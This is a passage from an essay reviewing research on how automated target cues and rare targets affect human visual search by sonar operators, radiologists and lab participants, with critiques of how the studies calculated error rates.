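When targets are rare, people are also tempted to stop searching early. If each object takes five seconds to check, the 585 marked objects take 49 minutes, with a target every 33 seconds on average. The 9,415 unmarked objects take 13 hours, with a target every 78 minutes on average.

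Even without cues, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect (Peltier, Guillory and colleagues, *The Low Prevalence Effect with Random Motion Stimuli*). Baggage screeners and radiologists may find a target in as few as 0.3 percent of searches (Peltier, 2017, *An Individual Differences Approach to Improving Low Target Prevalence Visual Search Performance*), and observers search for less time when targets are rare. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) proposed that rarity makes people give up sooner and also demand more evidence before calling something a target. Cues that are mostly false could make people demand even more evidence, and a system that marks nearly every target could make them give up even sooner.

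### Trained operators searching sonar images

US Navy operators look for threats on the seabed in sonar images collected by unmanned vehicles. They may go through an entire set of images without finding a threat. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) tested whether cues help in a simulation of this work. They analysed results from 36 active-duty personnel with formal training in the task.

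The researchers inserted realistic target objects into real scans from practice missions. Each continuous scan held five objects of a primary type, which mattered most, and five of two other types. Participants scrolled through the scan, drew a box around each suspected target, named its type and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The cue was a dashed circle around a possible primary target, which participants could accept or reject. The system missed some targets and marked some non-targets, at rates similar to those of systems in service. The researchers withheld the rates for security reasons.

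Participants stayed awake for about 24 hours and did four sessions of up to three hours each, starting at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., 12:30 a.m. and 7 a.m. the next day. Each participant worked without cues in one of the two daytime sessions and with cues in the other three sessions.

| | No cues, daytime | Cues, daytime | Cues, after midnight | Cues, next morning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes taken | 89 | 103 | 84 | 73 |
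| Primary targets found | 78.7% | 79.4% | 80.5% | 78.3% |
| True cues not accepted | – | 21.7% | 17.4% | 19.4% |
| False cues accepted | – | 26.8% | 21.2% | 23.1% |

In the daytime, cues made no difference to the share of targets found. Participants took 14 minutes longer with cues, but the statistical evidence for that difference was very weak. Each session had only five primary targets, so each miss lowered a participant's share by 20 percentage points, and a real gain or loss of several points could easily have gone unnoticed.

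Smith and colleagues also report false alarm rates of about 80 percent. They divided false reports by the sum of false reports and "correct rejections", but the only correct rejections they counted were secondary targets that participants named correctly and false cues that participants rejected. A participant who reported 12 pieces of debris and correctly named 3 secondary targets would have a false alarm rate of 80 percent, even if they had correctly ignored thousands of rocks.

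The rate was 80 percent without cues and 82 percent with them, but the researchers' conclusion that cues had no effect on it doesn't follow. Participants could reject false cues only when there were cues, and they rejected about three-quarters of them, which should have lowered the rate. Since the rate barely changed, either there were few false cues or participants made more false reports when they had cues. A count of false reports per scan would settle this. The sensitivity scores have the same weakness because they use the same rate.

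Participants failed to accept about a fifth of the true cues, and Smith and colleagues say that the system marked a high proportion of the primary targets. If it marked four of the five, participants missed about 1.0 targets in the daytime session, and about 0.9 of these were marked targets that they did not accept. On that assumption, nearly all of their misses were rejected true cues, and omission errors were rare.

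Participants also missed about a fifth of the targets when they had no cues. Circling the object evidently did little to help, which suggests that they had more trouble recognising targets than finding them. The scoring may hide a small benefit, however, because participants who identified a target correctly but didn't accept the circle around it were recorded as missing it.

In the daytime, participants rated their confidence at about 3.6 for correct reports and about 2.1 for false ones, with or without cues. By the last session, confidence in false reports had risen to 2.5, while confidence in correct ones had stayed the same. As operators tired, the ratings therefore became slightly less useful to commanders, who use them to decide what to send to investigate a threat. Trust in the system fell from 3.4 to 2.9 on a seven-point scale, although the system had not changed. Fatigue may explain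 this, or participants may have seen more of the system's mistakes.

The experiment had no night session without cues, so it can't show whether cues kept tired operators' performance from falling. Smith and colleagues doubt that they did, because trained operators in an earlier study maintained their performance without cues.

The experiment also does not show the effect of rarity, because every scan held the same number of targets. Participants without cues passed a primary target about every 18 minutes, which is less often than in most cueing experiments but far more often than in a mission with no threats. By the last session, participants may have noticed that every scan contained targets.

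### Changing prevalence and advice together

In *Exploring the Performance Consequences of Target Prevalence and Ecological Display Designs*, Kneeland, Houpt and Bennett had 56 students judge whether a bar on a screen was short or long. They varied prevalence by showing long bars in 10 percent of trials to some students and in 50 percent to others. In some blocks, the bar changed colour to show the judgment of an aid that was right 95 percent of the time. In others, a line across the display marked the halfway point between typical short and long bars. Some blocks had both the colour change and the line.

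Students who rarely saw long bars were much less willing to answer "long" than students who saw both lengths equally often. Their criterion averaged 0.57, compared with 0.02. The aid did not reduce this shift. At the average d′ when students had the aid alone, 1.96, this shift would raise the share of long bars missed from about 17 to 34 percent.

Help raised sensitivity from a d′ of 1.73 with neither kind to 2.14 with both. The researchers argue that decision aids might therefore weaken the low-prevalence effect. Higher sensitivity does mean fewer misses at the same criterion, but the evidence that the aid alone improved sensitivity was weak, and there was no sign in the experiment that it helped more when targets were rare.

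If the aid was equally accurate for both lengths, its own d′ was 3.3, and students would have done far better by copying it every time. They may have failed to do so partly because the advice came late. The colour appeared after a random delay averaging 0.68 seconds, while students with rare long bars answered after an average of 0.46 seconds, so they probably gave many of their answers before seeing it.

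Judging a single bar also involves no search. Russell and Kunar (2012) tested cues in a search task, first with targets in only 2 percent of trials for most people, then with targets more common. According to Kneeland and colleagues' summary, people did better with cues but still missed more targets when targets were rare. Because of the order, habits from the many trials with rare targets may have carried over and affected the comparison.

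Melina Kunar and her colleagues at the University of Warwick later studied simulated cancer screening with people who had no medical training. *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017) confirmed the low-prevalence effect in this task and also tested software cues. People missed few cancers when the software marked them. When it marked the wrong place or left a cancer unmarked, they made many false alarms and missed many cancers. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) also describes correct cues as helpful and incorrect ones as harmful.

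People therefore don't ignore cues altogether when targets are rare, although the accuracy calculation might suggest they would. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) studied software that gives a two-way recommendation instead of marking the image. Both kinds of error rose when the software failed, and they too describe this as over-reliance. But as in the aircraft experiment, following wrong advice doesn't by itself show that people trusted it too much.

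Other remedies for the low-prevalence effect have weakened it without eliminating it, according to a review by Horowitz (2017) cited by Kneeland and colleagues. In the experiments reviewed, researchers gave people misleading feedback about how common targets were, mixed in short bursts of frequent targets, or rewarded people for finding targets.

### Cues that end the search

Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, tested whether cues make people stop searching too soon. The 163 people in the analysis looked for a T among eleven Ls in a grainy background that imitated breast tissue. One picture in three contained a T. They pressed one of two keys to report whether they thought a T was present.

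One group had no cues. The other two saw a red circle around a letter in every picture with a T and in half of the pictures without one. When there was a T, the circle was on it 75 percent of the time for the "high-predictive" group and 25 percent for the "low-predictive" group. The researchers did not tell participants how accurate the circles were.

| | No cues | Low-predictive | High-predictive |
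|---|---|---|---|
| All targets found | 63% | 67% | 78% |
| Targets found when circled | – | 84% | 89% |
| Targets found when the circle was elsewhere | – | 62% | 42% |
| Seconds before answering "absent" correctly, circle shown | – | 4.5 | 3.3 |

People with no cues took 4.4 seconds to answer "absent" correctly for the same pictures. The high-predictive group gave up about a second sooner. When the circle was on an L, that group found 42 percent of the targets that were elsewhere, whereas people with no cues found 63 percent.

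This is unusually good evidence that cues cause omission errors. The groups saw the same pictures, so the difficulty of the uncued targets can't explain the difference, as it could in the 1997 radar study. The recorded misses also exclude accepted false targets, because anyone who mistook the circled L for a T would have pressed "present" and been scored as correct. Every recorded miss was therefore a failure to report any target, apart from a few searches that ran out of time.

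Stopping early was partly reasonable. In the high-predictive group, the chance that a picture contained a T was one in three before the person looked. If the circle was on an L, the chance fell to one in five, because the system circled most Ts. In the low-predictive group, it rose to three in seven. After rejecting a cue from a good system, a person is therefore searching the rest of the picture for a target that is less likely to be there.

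Participants seem to have understood this. At the end, the high-predictive group estimated the chance of a target elsewhere at 23 percent and the low-predictive group at 37 percent, fairly close to the true 20 and 43 percent. Moher and colleagues give 12.5 and 37.5 percent as the correct answers, but those are shares of all pictures with circles, including those where the circle was on the target.

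The high-predictive group also answered faster when there was no circle, in 3.5 seconds compared with 4.4 without cues. In the cued groups, a picture without a circle never contained a T, and some people may have noticed. People may also have learned to search less in general because the circles usually showed them where to look. The circle itself still had an effect, since this group answered about a quarter of a second sooner when it was there.

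Moher and colleagues also describe an eye-tracking study by Drew and others (2012), in which people looked at less of the picture when it had red marks. They were more likely to miss a target elsewhere when a mark was on a non-target. Unlike the Illinois experiments on attentional tunnelling, this study shows where people looked.

Kunar and Watson found that people who were told to ignore the cues missed fewer targets and made fewer false alarms when cues were wrong, though the cues still had some influence. Kunar's work and the eye-tracking study also suggest that cues do more harm when they appear with the picture than when they appear after the reader has made an initial decision. A sonar operator could take the extra time to search before seeing the cues, but a gunner whose targets are moving usually couldn't.

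### Correct marks that radiologists ignored

Radiologists are experts who search for rare targets in their work. AuntMinnie's *Why are correct CAD marks ignored* reports on CADET II, a British screening trial in which single readers used software that marked suspicious areas. The software's marks were known for 201 cancers. The readers recalled 160 of these patients for further tests, but did not recall 16 others whose cancers the software had marked correctly.

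The other 25 missed cancers presumably had no correct mark. We cannot say how many of these were omission errors caused by the software without knowing how many the readers would have found on their own. Readers rejected at least 9 percent of the correctly marked cancers, a minimum that assumes all 160 recalled cancers had correct marks. Fiona Gilbert and her colleagues found no obvious pattern in the size or number of marks, or in the type of lesion, that would explain these rejections.

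These readers ignored marks that were mixed in with a great many false ones, as happens in surveillance, but a mammogram is otherwise easier to search than a battlefield. The image is still, every examination shows the same part of the body, and the reader can compare the two breasts. A false report also does less harm than shooting at the wrong vehicle, because a recalled patient is given more tests.

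### From scenes full of targets to nearly empty ones

Most military cueing experiments put a target in every scene or every few minutes, so their error rates can be badly misleading when applied to surveillance. If operators handled cues as the sonar participants did in the daytime, they would accept about 70 true cues and 133 false ones in the example with 100 targets in 10,000 objects. Nearly two-thirds of their reports from marked objects would be wrong, even though they would have rejected most of the false cues.

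As targets got rarer, operators would probably become more cautious, making fewer false reports but rejecting more true cues. But Moher and colleagues note that people's readiness to report a target can lag behind changes in prevalence, so an operator trained on scenes full of targets may be too ready to report them on his first quiet patrols.

Rarity could even have the opposite effect. Levari and colleagues (2018) found that when examples of a category became rarer, people widened the category to include things they had previously excluded. Feedback seems to affect which way people shift. Kneeland's students learned after every trial whether they were right, but an operator who dismisses a real target may never learn of the mistake.

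Omission errors are harder to predict. People may stop searching early when the system marks most targets, and may distrust its cues when most of them are false. In Moher's experiment, the system that marked more of the targets also had a larger share of true cues. The example system marks 90 percent of the targets, more than Moher's better system, but only 15 percent of its cues are true, close to the 12.5 percent of Moher's worse system. A sensitive detector produces this combination when targets are rare, but no experiment described here tests it.

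An operator who never looked at an unmarked object would lose only the 10 uncued targets, while one who rejected a fifth of the true cues, as the sonar participants did, would lose 18. In imagery with few targets and a sensitive detector, rejected true cues may therefore be a bigger problem than the omission errors that worried the Illinois researchers. The exception is when the uncued targets share a feature, such as a new kind of camouflage, because an enemy who discovers that the software misses it will use it more.

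Duration also matters. Paavola and Moore (2025) point out in *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes* that standard search experiments use still displays, while people such as lifeguards watch moving scenes continuously for rare events. A drone operator's work is more like a lifeguard's. The operator has no picture to finish and no "absent" key to press, so stopping early would mean letting his attention drift.

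*Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* tested experts under real conditions by adding 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to a screening service's normal work over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, which let the researchers compare error rates on identical images. The Navy already knows how to insert realistic targets into real sonar scans. It could add them to routine training data, mark only some of them, and count how many marked and unmarked targets its operators report.
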